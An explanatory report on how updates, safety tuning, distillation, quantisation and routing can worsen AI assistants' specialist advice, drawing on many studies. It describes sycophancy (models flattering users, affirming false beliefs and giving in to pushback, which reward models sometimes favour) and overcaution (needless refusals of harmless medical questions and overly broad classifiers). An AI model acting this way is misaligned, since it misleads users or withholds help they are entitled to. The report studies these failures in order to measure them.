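The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few subjective impressions. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

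By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see the problem clearly, and it began the rollback on Monday, April 28. It then promised to treat issues with behaviour, including deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch. It said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be minor.

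OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which had not been a primary focus. The company had therefore underrated the use in which a sycophantic model does the most harm. The update clearly made the model worse at personal conversations, but it is unknown how much worse. It is also unknown whether specialist advice suffered, since OpenAI's account includes no measurements of the update's effect on answers about health, money or law.

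### Why ratings can rise while advice gets worse

The GPT-4o update fits a more general argument:

1. Raters reward the qualities they can judge.
2. In specialist fields, most raters can judge tone better than substance.
3. Training moves a model towards whatever the ratings reward.
4. The substance of specialist advice can therefore get worse while its ratings improve.

Ratings from real users support the claim that people reward what they can judge. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to sort more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude. Conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were also above average in the few conversations with signs that the user had adopted a false belief. They were far lower when users had acted on Claude's words, for example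 by sending a message it had drafted, and showed signs of regret, apparently because people penalize harm they notice. Each rating covers a whole conversation, though, so it isn't certain which part the user liked.

Evidence from medicine and finance supports the claim about tone and substance. In the telemedicine study by Shekar and colleagues, lay readers judged 95% of the accurate AI answers to be valid, along with 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the doctors' replies. The readers also found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand than the doctors' replies. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn much more about clear writing than about medicine.

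In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues gave people a fictional investor's profile and had them discuss four shares with an AI adviser. The participants then ranked the shares, and the researchers scored how closely their rankings matched an expert's, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning none. In one experiment, 31 people tried both an extroverted adviser and a conscientious one. Their rankings matched the expert's less closely after they talked to the extroverted adviser (0.12, compared with 0.26), but they were more willing to use that adviser (5.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.9).

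With so few people, the difference in rankings could be due to chance, but the difference in willingness probably isn't (p = 0.005). In the other experiment, an adviser that knew the investor's preferences raised agreement with the expert from 0.11 to 0.31, yet participants trusted it no more than one that didn't know them. The adviser ran on a small model that is now old, but the finding should still apply because it concerns the people who rated the adviser, who have not changed.

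How relevant a legal answer looks can be a poor guide to whether it is correct. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) scored models' answers for relevance and correctness and found almost no correlation between the two (0.08). An automatic measure produced the relevance scores, but a rater without legal training has to rely on much the same cues.

The evidence that training follows the ratings is more mixed. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user hinted at a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of the questions, but the corrections scored higher on most questions. Having a model write many answers and keeping the highest-scoring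 one increased agreement with the user where agreeing answers had scored higher, and reduced it on the other questions.

Sharma and colleagues ran a similar test with an Anthropic reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 prompts designed to draw out harmful deference, such as a user asking Claude to make a moral judgment for them. Picking the answer the reward model scored highest, from up to 32, barely changed how often the answer was harmful. A broader reward can apparently offset much of the effect of raw user feedback, even if it doesn't reverse it.

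Thumbs ratings may be especially risky because the person who asked the question also rates the answer. Someone who believes that antibiotics cure colds is likely to prefer an answer that says so, whereas an independent rater may not share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on askers' ratings produces more sycophancy, but they haven't tested it.

Training on user feedback can therefore make specialist advice worse, but the argument doesn't establish that it generally does. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model, one with user feedback as a reward and one without, and having specialists grade both without knowing which is which. The second copy is needed for comparison because further training can also damage advice in other ways, such as by making a model forget what it knew.

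### Experts, rubrics and checkable answers

Companies can hire raters who understand the subject, which helps, but experts have weaknesses as raters too. Shekar and colleagues asked physicians to grade replies written by doctors and by an AI. Physicians who didn't know the source rated the two about equally, while those who knew it gave the AI's replies much lower marks. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both therapists and ordinary users rated AI answers above those of licensed therapists, yet the therapists were reluctant to recommend AI for anything beyond general information. The AI answers may have been better, or the therapists may also have responded to their tone.

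Experts also disagree. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), specialists rated mental-health answers differently because they held different clinical philosophies, so averaging their scores doesn't settle who is right. Clinicians in *The Persona Paradox* (2026) were more confident when comparing the safety of answers than the quality of the reasoning.

The usual training method also treats every rater's choice as the same kind of evidence. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) gives the example of two clinicians who reject a recommended diabetes drug, one a novice who doesn't know the drug and the other an experienced doctor who has seen that the patient's potassium is too high. A standard reward model would record both choices as a preference against the drug. The choice of raters also matters for non-specialist questions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*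 (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

Rubrics like HealthBench's make more efficient use of experts, who write the criteria only once. OpenAI's mental-health update of October 2025 relied on clinicians' guidance in a similar way, and bad replies dropped afterward, which is good evidence that the method can work in training.

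The weak point of this training is the grader. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took a Polish legal qualifying exam, and another model's grades differed substantially from the human examiners' grades. The examiners also warned that the "deceptive fluency" of the answers could mislead inexperienced lawyers. The models in that study are now old, but a newer grader can also miss flaws, and training will tend to reinforce the flaws it misses.

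The best protection is to reward the model when a program confirms that its answer is correct, so a wrong answer gets no reward even if it agrees with the user. This works well for mathematics and code, and it could work for a tax calculation with one correct result. It is much harder to apply to a parent's question about a feverish child, because the right reply may be another question, and nobody tells the company what happened to the child.

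Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted fix that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the 60% preference example, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the raters' leaning and keep the model at 30%. But the company needs a reliable way to detect such answers, and in a specialist field that means knowing which of the user's beliefs are false.

### Sycophancy in different fields

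Anthropic measured sycophancy in roughly 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic grader checked whether Claude pushed back when it should, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships were 12% of the total but about a third of the sycophantic ones. The average in the other fields, including health, finance and law, was below 7%.

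Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which people pushed back, twice the rate in other conversations. People pushed back most often about relationships, where Claude also had only one side of the story. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) cites two studies from the same year in which many models gave in to the first pushbacks in medical conversations.

The rates in specialist fields may be low partly because graders miss some cases. In *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations, models often accepted a client's version of events and built a professional-looking legal case on it. Such advice can look like good service because it contains no flattery or sudden change of mind. The test could detect the problem only by comparing the advice with the court record. An automatic grader that reads only the conversation would probably miss much of it.

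To train newer models, Anthropic wrote artificial conversations about relationships, based on the ways it had found people pushing back. Claude produced two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. This is still preference optimisation, but based on principles instead of users' approval. To test the result, Anthropic had its models continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it also improved across guidance as a whole.

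The new training data may not explain all of the improvement. Anthropic changed many other things between the two models and says it can't isolate the data's effect. It also chose test conversations in which older models had failed, which probably makes the newer model's improvement look larger. Still, the result suggests that a company can reduce sycophancy in one field without increasing it in others.

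Current models still show sycophancy under sustained pressure. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 390 scenarios, with a simulated user pressing the model over five messages in each. The share of conversations with a sycophantic failure ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 and 27% for GPT-6 Astra to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Failures were most common on family and friends and least common on science and technology, which broadly matches Anthropic's pattern. The scenarios are deliberately difficult, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. Because 94% of the failures came after the model's first reply, a test that stops there would miss nearly all of them.

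A system prompt that told the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy sharply, to 3% for GPT-6 Astra and 7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the models evidently could resist the pressure but did not do so by default. The same prompt made them colder. In 110 separate scenarios that tested whether a model responded properly to the user's feelings, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 1.8% to 12.8%. Pulipaka and colleagues also wrote a prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth. It made the four models they tested much less sycophantic without making them colder, although the models gave in somewhat more often than under the accuracy prompt. The researchers had tuned this prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

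## Safety tuning, refusals and missing warnings

Safety tuning is training that changes when a model refuses, warns, hedges or refers the user to a professional. Making a model more cautious can lead it to withhold safe and useful answers, such as when a nurse asks what dose of morphine is lethal. Advice can also get worse when the training reduces caution, because the model may leave out an important warning or stop asking an important question, such as how old a feverish baby is.

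*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rates how cautious a reply is on a five-point scale. A direct answer scores 1, a reply that hedges or omits key details scores 2, and a plain refusal scores 3. A refusal that cites policy scores 4, and one that also blocks safe related requests or ends the conversation scores 5. A change from 1 to 2 is easy to miss because the reply still looks like an answer.

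### How refusals spread to harmless questions

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on dangerous requests paired with refusals. Many of these requests contain words such as "overdose" or "kill", so the model may learn to refuse based on those words, which doctors and patients also use, rather than on the danger. *CLINIC* (2025), a test of language models for healthcare, includes safe questions with alarming wording, such as questions about killing bacteria or using opioids in palliative care.

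Measurements inside models fit this account, in which a model refuses whatever falls on the wrong side of a boundary. *OR-Bench* (2024) collected 80,000 harmless prompts that might trigger a refusal and picked out 1,000 especially difficult ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) examined how two small open models represent these prompts internally. The prompts that models rarely refuse lay close to ordinary harmless requests, while the difficult ones lay closer to harmful requests. This is only a correlation, and the two models are now old.

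When dangerous requests are rare, most of the requests a model refuses will be harmless, even if it is fairly accurate at telling the two apart. Suppose one in 1,000 questions about drug doses comes from someone planning harm, and the model refuses 90% of the dangerous questions and 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 questions, it refuses 90 dangerous ones and 1,998 harmless ones, so 96% of its refusals are mistakes.

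Most recent models seldom refuse medical questions outright. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages and found refusal rates of 0.44% for GPT-4o, 0.06% for GPT-5.4 and zero for Gemini 3 Flash. It counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained no useful information, so heavily hedged answers were not counted. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) found no refusals in 1,600 sampled answers, even to potentially hazardous questions.

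Refusal rates are higher for harmless instructions to a robot that looks after patients. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models, which refused 11.9% of these instructions on average. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%, more than other Claude models. Models that refused more harmless instructions were no better at rejecting harmful ones (the correlation was −0.10), which suggests that models can be safe without needless refusals.

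Refusals can also appear or disappear with updates. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* (2026) found that chatbots' refusals to recommend remedies clustered on certain dates. The researchers inferred that the refusals depended more on changes to the chatbots than on the health complaint in the question.

### Claude Fable 5 and the medical exams

The largest documented rise in medical refusals between versions concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, compared it with older Claude models through the API and counted refusals separately from wrong answers:

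| | Opus 4.8, all questions | Fable 5, all questions | Fable 5, answered questions only | Fable 5 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MedQA (licensing exam)** | 95.0% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 17.4% |
| **PubMedQA (research abstracts)** | 75.2% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 20.0% |
| **MedXpertQA (specialist exams)** | 52.7% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 12.4% |

Opus 4.8 refused at most 0.4% of the questions on these tests. The new model mostly declined to answer, so anyone who looked only at the overall MedQA scores would wrongly conclude that it knew much less medicine.

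The comparison slightly favours Fable 5, because it sets Fable 5's score on only the questions it answered against Opus 4.8's score on all of them. This probably matters little on MedQA, where the other three models in the study all correctly answered 83% of the questions that Fable 5 got wrong or refused. On PubMedQA the figure was only 35%, so the refused questions may have been harder than average and Fable 5's score of 81.3% may be too high.

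On RareBench, which asks for a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. A plainer prompt, without the instruction to act as a clinical support system, recovered only 104 of them. The refusals depended partly on the disease. With the plainer prompt, Fable 5 still refused 99.7% of cases from a collection made up largely of inherited metabolic disorders, but only 48.8% from another, where the cases it answered were mostly adult autoimmune diseases. (Okonkwo and colleagues attribute these rates to the original prompt, but their case counts match the plainer one.)

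Safety tuning may not be the cause of the refusals. Most of the refused MedXpertQA questions came back with an empty reply and a refusal code, as though a separate program had blocked them. Anthropic runs a classifier for dangerous biology and chemistry that is supposed to pass blocked requests to Opus 4.8, but Okonkwo and colleagues saw no sign of this handoff and couldn't determine what had caused the refusals. The MedQA refusals look like the result of an overly broad restriction on biology, since 92% of them concerned the basic-science part of the exam, compared with 45% of the answered questions.

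### What safety training costs in ability

Safety training can also worsen the answers a model still gives. Researchers call this the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's reasoning performance from before safety training to after.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured it in s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model. They trained one copy on 1,000 harmful questions with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a flat refusal. Another copy learned from 1,000 examples with long reasoning. The researchers then tested both on competition mathematics, general mathematics and graduate-level science:

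| | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Before safety training** | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| **After training on short refusals** | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| **After training on long reasoning** | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals made the model very safe but halved its accuracy. Two other models also lost about 15 points on the science test after the same training. Safety training can also reduce accuracy without making a model safer. One of those two models, LIMO, lost eight points after training on the long examples, while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

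It is unclear how much of the loss comes from the safety content. The short examples all contained the same brief reasoning, so the model may have learned to reason less. Training a third copy on harmless questions with equally brief reasoning would help settle this. But short reasoning may not fully explain the loss, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter reasoning in the safety data gave a better balance between safety and ability.

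Huang and colleagues' experiment was also much cruder than a leading lab's post-training, which mixes safety examples with many other kinds. The size of the loss they found therefore can't be used to estimate the loss in ChatGPT or Claude. The closest figure for medicine comes from an early evaluation, cited by Okonkwo and colleagues, in which safety tuning lowered GPT-4's medical exam scores by three to five points.

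### Forgetting and the size of the shift

One likely reason for such losses is forgetting. A model uses the same weights for many skills, so training it on refusals also affects how it answers tax questions. If the new training data contain no tax questions, nothing corrects the damage.

Researchers can't test every old skill after each training run, so they have looked for a measure that predicts forgetting. One candidate is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old one's. To estimate it, researchers sample replies from the old model, divide each reply's probability under the old model by its probability under the new one, and average the logarithms of these ratios. If the old model gave two replies equally often and the new one gives them 60% and 40% of the time, the divergence is 0.02. If the new split is 90% and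 10%, it is 0.51.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that KL divergence, measured only on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. They trained many copies of a small Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. Some copies learned by imitating supplied answers (supervised fine-tuning), and others by reinforcement learning on answers they wrote themselves. For the same gain on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting. KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting, and for 96% in a simpler experiment with a small image network.

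In the image experiment, the researchers also worked out which correct labels would shift the network least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed the size of the shift deliberately.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning forgets less, but they doubt that KL divergence fully explains why. Across their models, methods and tasks, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation in forgetting. In one case, higher divergence came with less forgetting. A small Llama model trained on general-knowledge questions lost 34.6 points on other tasks when it learned from its own earlier answers, with a divergence of 39. When it learned from a larger model's answers, it lost 28.9 points,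 with a divergence of 48.

Chen and colleagues attribute the reduced forgetting in reinforcement learning to the use of fresh answers from the model being trained. Removing the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point made little difference in most of their reinforcement-learning runs. Supervised training also caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new examples at the start of each pass through the data.

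The two results conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues pooled tasks whose divergences range from under 70 for instruction-following to more than 1,000 for arithmetic puzzles, which could hide a closer relationship within each task. They also estimated each divergence from only 100 examples. Both teams agree that a model forgets less when it learns from answers close to its own. That would also fit Huang and colleagues' finding that training a smaller DeepSeek model on the long-reasoning safety data from a larger DeepSeek model lowered its score on the science test by only one point.

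Neither team tested specialist advice, and *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* notes that both studied controlled fine-tuning instead of real updates. A lab could reasonably run extra tests when the divergence is large, but a small divergence wouldn't justify skipping them, because an average over the new task can't show which old field got worse.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless medical exam questions weakened a Llama model's refusals of dangerous requests. An update meant to improve medical knowledge could therefore unintentionally weaken a model's safety behaviour.

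### The disappearing disclaimer

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) is the best-known evidence that AI models have become less cautious. The researchers collected 500 commonly searched medical questions about symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. They added 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images, each with a simple question such as what the X-ray means. Between February and April 2025, they submitted every item three times to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and the text questions also to DeepSeek's models.

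The share of answers to text questions with a medical disclaimer fell with each year of release:

| Model's release year | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| **2022** | 26.3% |
| **2023** | 12.4% |
| **2024** | 7.5% |
| **2025** | 0.97% |

The figure for 2022 comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the mix of companies changes from year to year. Successive versions of one model are better evidence that updates removed disclaimers. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 11.7% of its answers about mammograms. The August version included one in 1.7% of its answers, and the November version included none.

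For medical images, Sharma and colleagues report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second figure looks wrong, because the published rates for the four 2025 models average about 10%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers for 27% of mammograms, 69% of X-rays and 26% of skin images.

The results depend even more on what counts as a disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues counted only statements that the model is not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so "consult your physician" did not count. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) counted both in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. They gave 227 real patient queries to four models in July 2025 and found that 97% of the 908 answers told the person to consult a professional, at least if symptoms persisted. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers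 in Sharma and colleagues' test, but 89% of its answers in the 2026 study contained an explicit or urgent referral.

Both kinds of error also appear in the data from Reis and colleagues. In 4 of 160 answers to high-urgency queries, the model did not plainly tell the person to see a professional. In 15 of 308 answers to low-urgency queries, it told the person to seek care urgently when they could probably have waited. These small counts are approximate because GPT-4o rated the answers, and it agreed only moderately with doctors for some models.

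### Whether disclaimers protect anyone

Sharma and colleagues regard the missing disclaimers as a lost safeguard, because readers may mistake fluent answers for a doctor's advice. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, Pat Pataranutaporn of MIT suggested that companies may leave disclaimers out so that people worry less about false medical advice and use the product more.

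Others regard disclaimers as boilerplate. Reis and colleagues cite one study in which a disclaimer made people significantly more likely to contact a healthcare professional, and another that suggests little effect. Denecke and Gabarron found mixed results using imagined scenarios. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) tested a stronger instruction, which told people to stay sceptical and check every piece of AI advice. It helped them in only one of four experiments.

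A standard disclaimer also doesn't show whether a particular answer is dangerous. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* (2025) compared how often answers about ten eye emergencies carried a disclaimer with how often they were potentially harmful. It found almost no correlation for DeepSeek R1, so readers who took more care when they saw a disclaimer from that model would have gained little protection.

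The evidence is thin, but it suggests that losing a standard disclaimer does limited harm. Since losing an urgent warning can be dangerous, a regression test should count the two separately. A single rate of "safety messages" could stay level while standard disclaimers replace urgent warnings.

### Why OpenAI cut caveats from GPT-5.3 Instant

GPT-5.3 Instant shows how hard it is to separate useful caution from excessive caution. OpenAI wrote in its launch post, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (March 3, 2026), that users had found GPT-5.2 Instant "overly cautious or preachy" and that it sometimes refused questions it could safely answer. The new model was meant to refuse less, moralise less before answering, and drop unnecessary caveats.

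OpenAI illustrated the change with a question about the path of an arrow in long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant first explained at length that it couldn't help anyone hit a real target, then offered general physics. GPT-5.3 Instant agreed to help at once, asked about the bow, distance and wind, and gave a sample calculation. The second answer is better for most people who ask about archery.

The same release scored about ten points lower on emergency triage in OpenAI's own health test. Some circumstantial evidence suggests that the model may have lost its warnings along with its caveats. VentureBeat noted that it had regressed on disallowed sexual content as well as self-harm, which would be consistent with training that made it less cautious in general. OpenAI described the model's safety measures as largely the same as its predecessor's, so a deliberate change to them is a less likely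 explanation.

Other evidence fits this explanation less well. The new model improved on hedging and on asking for missing information, so it had not become less careful in every respect. OpenAI also changed the model's writing style, factual accuracy and use of web results. It reported 19.7% fewer hallucinations (invented facts) without web search and 26.8% fewer with it on a test of high-stakes subjects including medicine, law and finance. Any of these changes could have affected triage, and some of the measured loss could be due to chance.

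OpenAI could find the cause with an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient from the training and keeps the rest. It would train four versions from the same starting weights, with and without the push for fewer caveats, and with and without the other changes. The triage scores might look like this invented example:

| | Caveats as before | Fewer caveats |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the other changes** | 90% | 84% |
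| **With the other changes** | 88% | 80% |

Here, cutting caveats lowers the score by six points on its own and by eight when the other changes are already in place, so it would be the main cause of the ten-point loss. If the right-hand column matched the left, OpenAI could rule out cutting caveats as a cause. The company would need to train each version several times to rule out differences due to the random seed alone. Since OpenAI reduced both refusals and caveats, further runs could measure the effect of each separately.

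Outsiders can't run this experiment without OpenAI's training data. But they could compare the two snapshots on emergency questions and sort what the newer one left out into disclaimers, urgent warnings and questions to the user. This would show whether warnings had disappeared along with the disclaimers, though it wouldn't prove the cause.

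## Smaller models, routing and system prompts

A company can also make advice worse while trying to make a product cheaper, faster or safer to release. It may replace a large model with a smaller one trained to imitate it (distillation), which has a new set of weights. It may store the existing weights less precisely (quantisation), which changes most of them slightly. Or it may keep the weights the same and change which model answers, how long the model reasons, or the system prompt.

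### Why distillation neglects rare subjects

In distillation, a large model (the teacher) answers many prompts, and a smaller one (the student) learns to give each possible answer the same probability as the teacher does. Training tries to minimise

loss = average over all training prompts of D(teacher, student),

where D is the gap between the two models' probabilities for a given prompt, usually a KL divergence. Sorting the prompts by subject turns this into

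loss = share₁ × gap₁ + share₂ × gap₂ + …

A subject with 0.1% of the prompts therefore has 0.1% of the weight.

A small student model doesn't have the capacity to match its teacher on everything, so training uses the capacity it has where that lowers the loss most. Suppose 0.1% of the training prompts are about tax and 30% are everyday writing. Learning the exceptions to a tax rule narrows the gap between student and teacher on tax prompts by 1.0, which lowers the loss by 0.001. Using the same capacity to narrow the gap on writing prompts by just 0.01 would lower the loss by 0.003. Training therefore favours writing, even though the average improvement on a tax prompt would have been 100 times as large.

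The student model will keep some of its tax ability, because it needs arithmetic and careful reading for other subjects too. It is most likely to lose facts that only tax questions use, such as thresholds and exemptions. A company can protect these facts by adding tax prompts. If tax made up 2% of the prompts, learning those facts would lower the loss by 0.02, far more than improving the writing would.

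The choice of D also matters. Suppose the teacher mentions a rare diagnosis in 5% of its replies to a question, and the student in only 0.1%. The traditional measure, forward KL divergence, averages over the teacher's replies and gives a gap of about 0.15. Reverse KL divergence averages over the student's replies and gives about 0.05, so training penalizes the student less for rarely mentioning the diagnosis. According to *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026), recent methods increasingly use the reverse form because it works better in practice. Small students have difficulty matching the teacher's probabilities for its many unlikely words, and the reverse form focuses training on the likely ones.

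A student model may also lose habits that its main test doesn't measure. For assistants in high-risk fields, *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) recommends checking whether the student's confidence still matches its accuracy and whether it still declines questions it can't answer and refers people to an expert. These recommendations draw on studies of other tasks, so it is unknown how often medical or legal assistants lose these habits.

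### What smaller and compressed models forget

Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, tested two students of Llama 3.1 8B. Engineers had made each by removing about half of the original model and training the rest to imitate it:

| | Original | Student with fewer layers | Student with narrower layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU)** | 61.4% | 60.9% | 58.0% |
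| **School mathematics (GSM8K)** | 76.8% | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| **Following instructions (IFBench)** | 28.3% | 14.0% | 12.7% |

The student model appears to reason less well but retain its knowledge, although a multiple-choice test shows only that it can recognise an answer. It also follows instructions less well, which could harm its advice because companies rely on written instructions to make a model mention risks.

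In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight open models in seven ways, including quantisation and pruning (deleting weights), and recorded which short answers went wrong first. Answers the models had to write failed sooner than answers they could pick from a list.

Wang and Bagci also found that damaged models tended to lose rare answers sooner than common ones. They took facts that the undamaged model knew and counted how often each answer appeared in a large public collection of training text. The correlation between an answer's frequency and its survival was about 0.4. When a damaged model got a capital city wrong, it usually named one that appears more often in text.

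Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, seem to find the opposite. In their tests of three models, heavy compression reduced accuracy by a larger fraction on well-known subjects than on obscure ones, though accuracy on the well-known subjects was still higher. Wang and Bagci attribute the difference to Wu and colleagues sorting questions by the fame of the subject instead of the rarity of the answer. In Wang and Bagci's data, the frequency of a capital predicted whether the model retained it, while the frequency of the country made little difference. If that holds in medicine, compression is more likely to erase the rare cause of a common symptom than the common treatment for a rare disease.

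Very heavy quantisation shows the pattern most clearly. In *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), three small models reduced to roughly two bits per weight lost 42% to 49% of their performance on defining rare words, but showed no significant change on common ones. The paper's title refers to the fact that such models can still write the words they can't define. So a fluent reply that names a drug is poor evidence that the model can give much accurate information about it.

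Tests on medical questions suggest that milder quantisation does little damage. Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, compressed five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from 16 bits per weight to 8 and then to 4. At 8 bits, no model lost more than 1.9% of its score on any multiple-choice test. At 4 bits, the medical model Med42 fell from 61.0% to 56.9% on licensing-exam questions. That result is a better guide than the largest multiple-choice loss at 4 bits, 19.7%, which came from BioMistral's fall from 21.3% to 17.1% on a test with four options per question, where it was already scoring below chance.

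In the same study, Qwen2.5 7B quantised to 4 bits lost only 3% of its score on a sample of HealthBench conversations, but 27% on those that called for an emergency referral. Llama 3.1 8B showed the reverse, losing 23% overall and less than 3% on emergencies. The sample had just 19 emergency conversations, and each model graded its own replies, so quantisation may have changed the grading as well as the advice.

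Larger models may hold up better when quantized. *Quantized Large Language Models in Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2025) found that 4-bit versions of medical models with about 70 billion parameters did almost as well as the originals on a drug-interaction dataset. But that task involves finding interactions described in a text, so it doesn't test whether a model recalls an interaction the patient didn't ask about.

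A model can also still give the right answer but justify it less well. *When Quantization Preserves Accuracy but Not Evidence* (Kim, Kim and Goebel, 2026) gives the example of a cancer patient on morphine who develops nerve pain. The original and the quantised model both chose the correct treatment, but the quantised one added an unsupported claim that the patient's morphine and laxative might have contributed to the pain. A patient who believed this might stop taking the morphine.

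Average scores can miss changes in a compressed model's answers. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study in which quantisation flipped between 5% and 13.6% of answers while accuracy fell by less than 2%. Users also get little warning. Wu and colleagues, like Wang and Bagci, found that compressed models often remain confident in their new mistakes.

These experiments make distillation and heavy quantisation plausible causes of lost specialist knowledge, but they used open models far smaller than the leading assistants, and none tested legal advice. No company has publicly traced a regression in an assistant's advice to either method. A missed rare disease doesn't necessarily mean a model has regressed, because models often miss rare diseases even before compression. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which uncompressed open models missed about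 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt described the patient's signs.

### Can a small new model beat a large old one?

A smaller model can often match or beat the older model it replaces, because training methods improve quickly. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of OpenAI's August models, outscored every earlier Instant model on HealthBench Professional. A smaller replacement is therefore not necessarily a regression. A student model, which is trained to imitate a larger teacher model, may give better advice than the old model even if it falls short of its teacher.

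Model size seems to affect factual recall more than it affects skills. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields including health, law and business, without web search. Claude Opus 4.1 answered 36% correctly, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer and smaller model, answered 16%. Far better models have since replaced both, but the comparison shows that a newer model from the same company can recall far fewer facts.

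The smaller model, Haiku, also declined to answer more often. Jackson and colleagues' published rates imply that it gave a wrong answer to about 22% of all the questions, compared with about 31% for Opus. For someone with a legal question, "I don't know" may be better than an invented rule, so Haiku was arguably safer even though it gave fewer correct answers.

Web search can make up for missing facts, but only if the model searches for the right thing. A model that hasn't learned that two drugs interact may not search for the interaction. To find out whether a smaller replacement is good enough, a company has to compare it with the old model on rare questions in each field, giving both the same tools.

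### How a request reaches a weaker model

Routing can change which model answers a question without changing any model's weights. A person may have used up their allowance of the better model, or a router may classify the question as easy. A safety classifier may also block the better model from answering, as happened with Claude Fable 5.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that checked whether requests involved topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests, and the app told the user about the switch. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average but affected most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic had deliberately made the classifiers too broad to release the model sooner.

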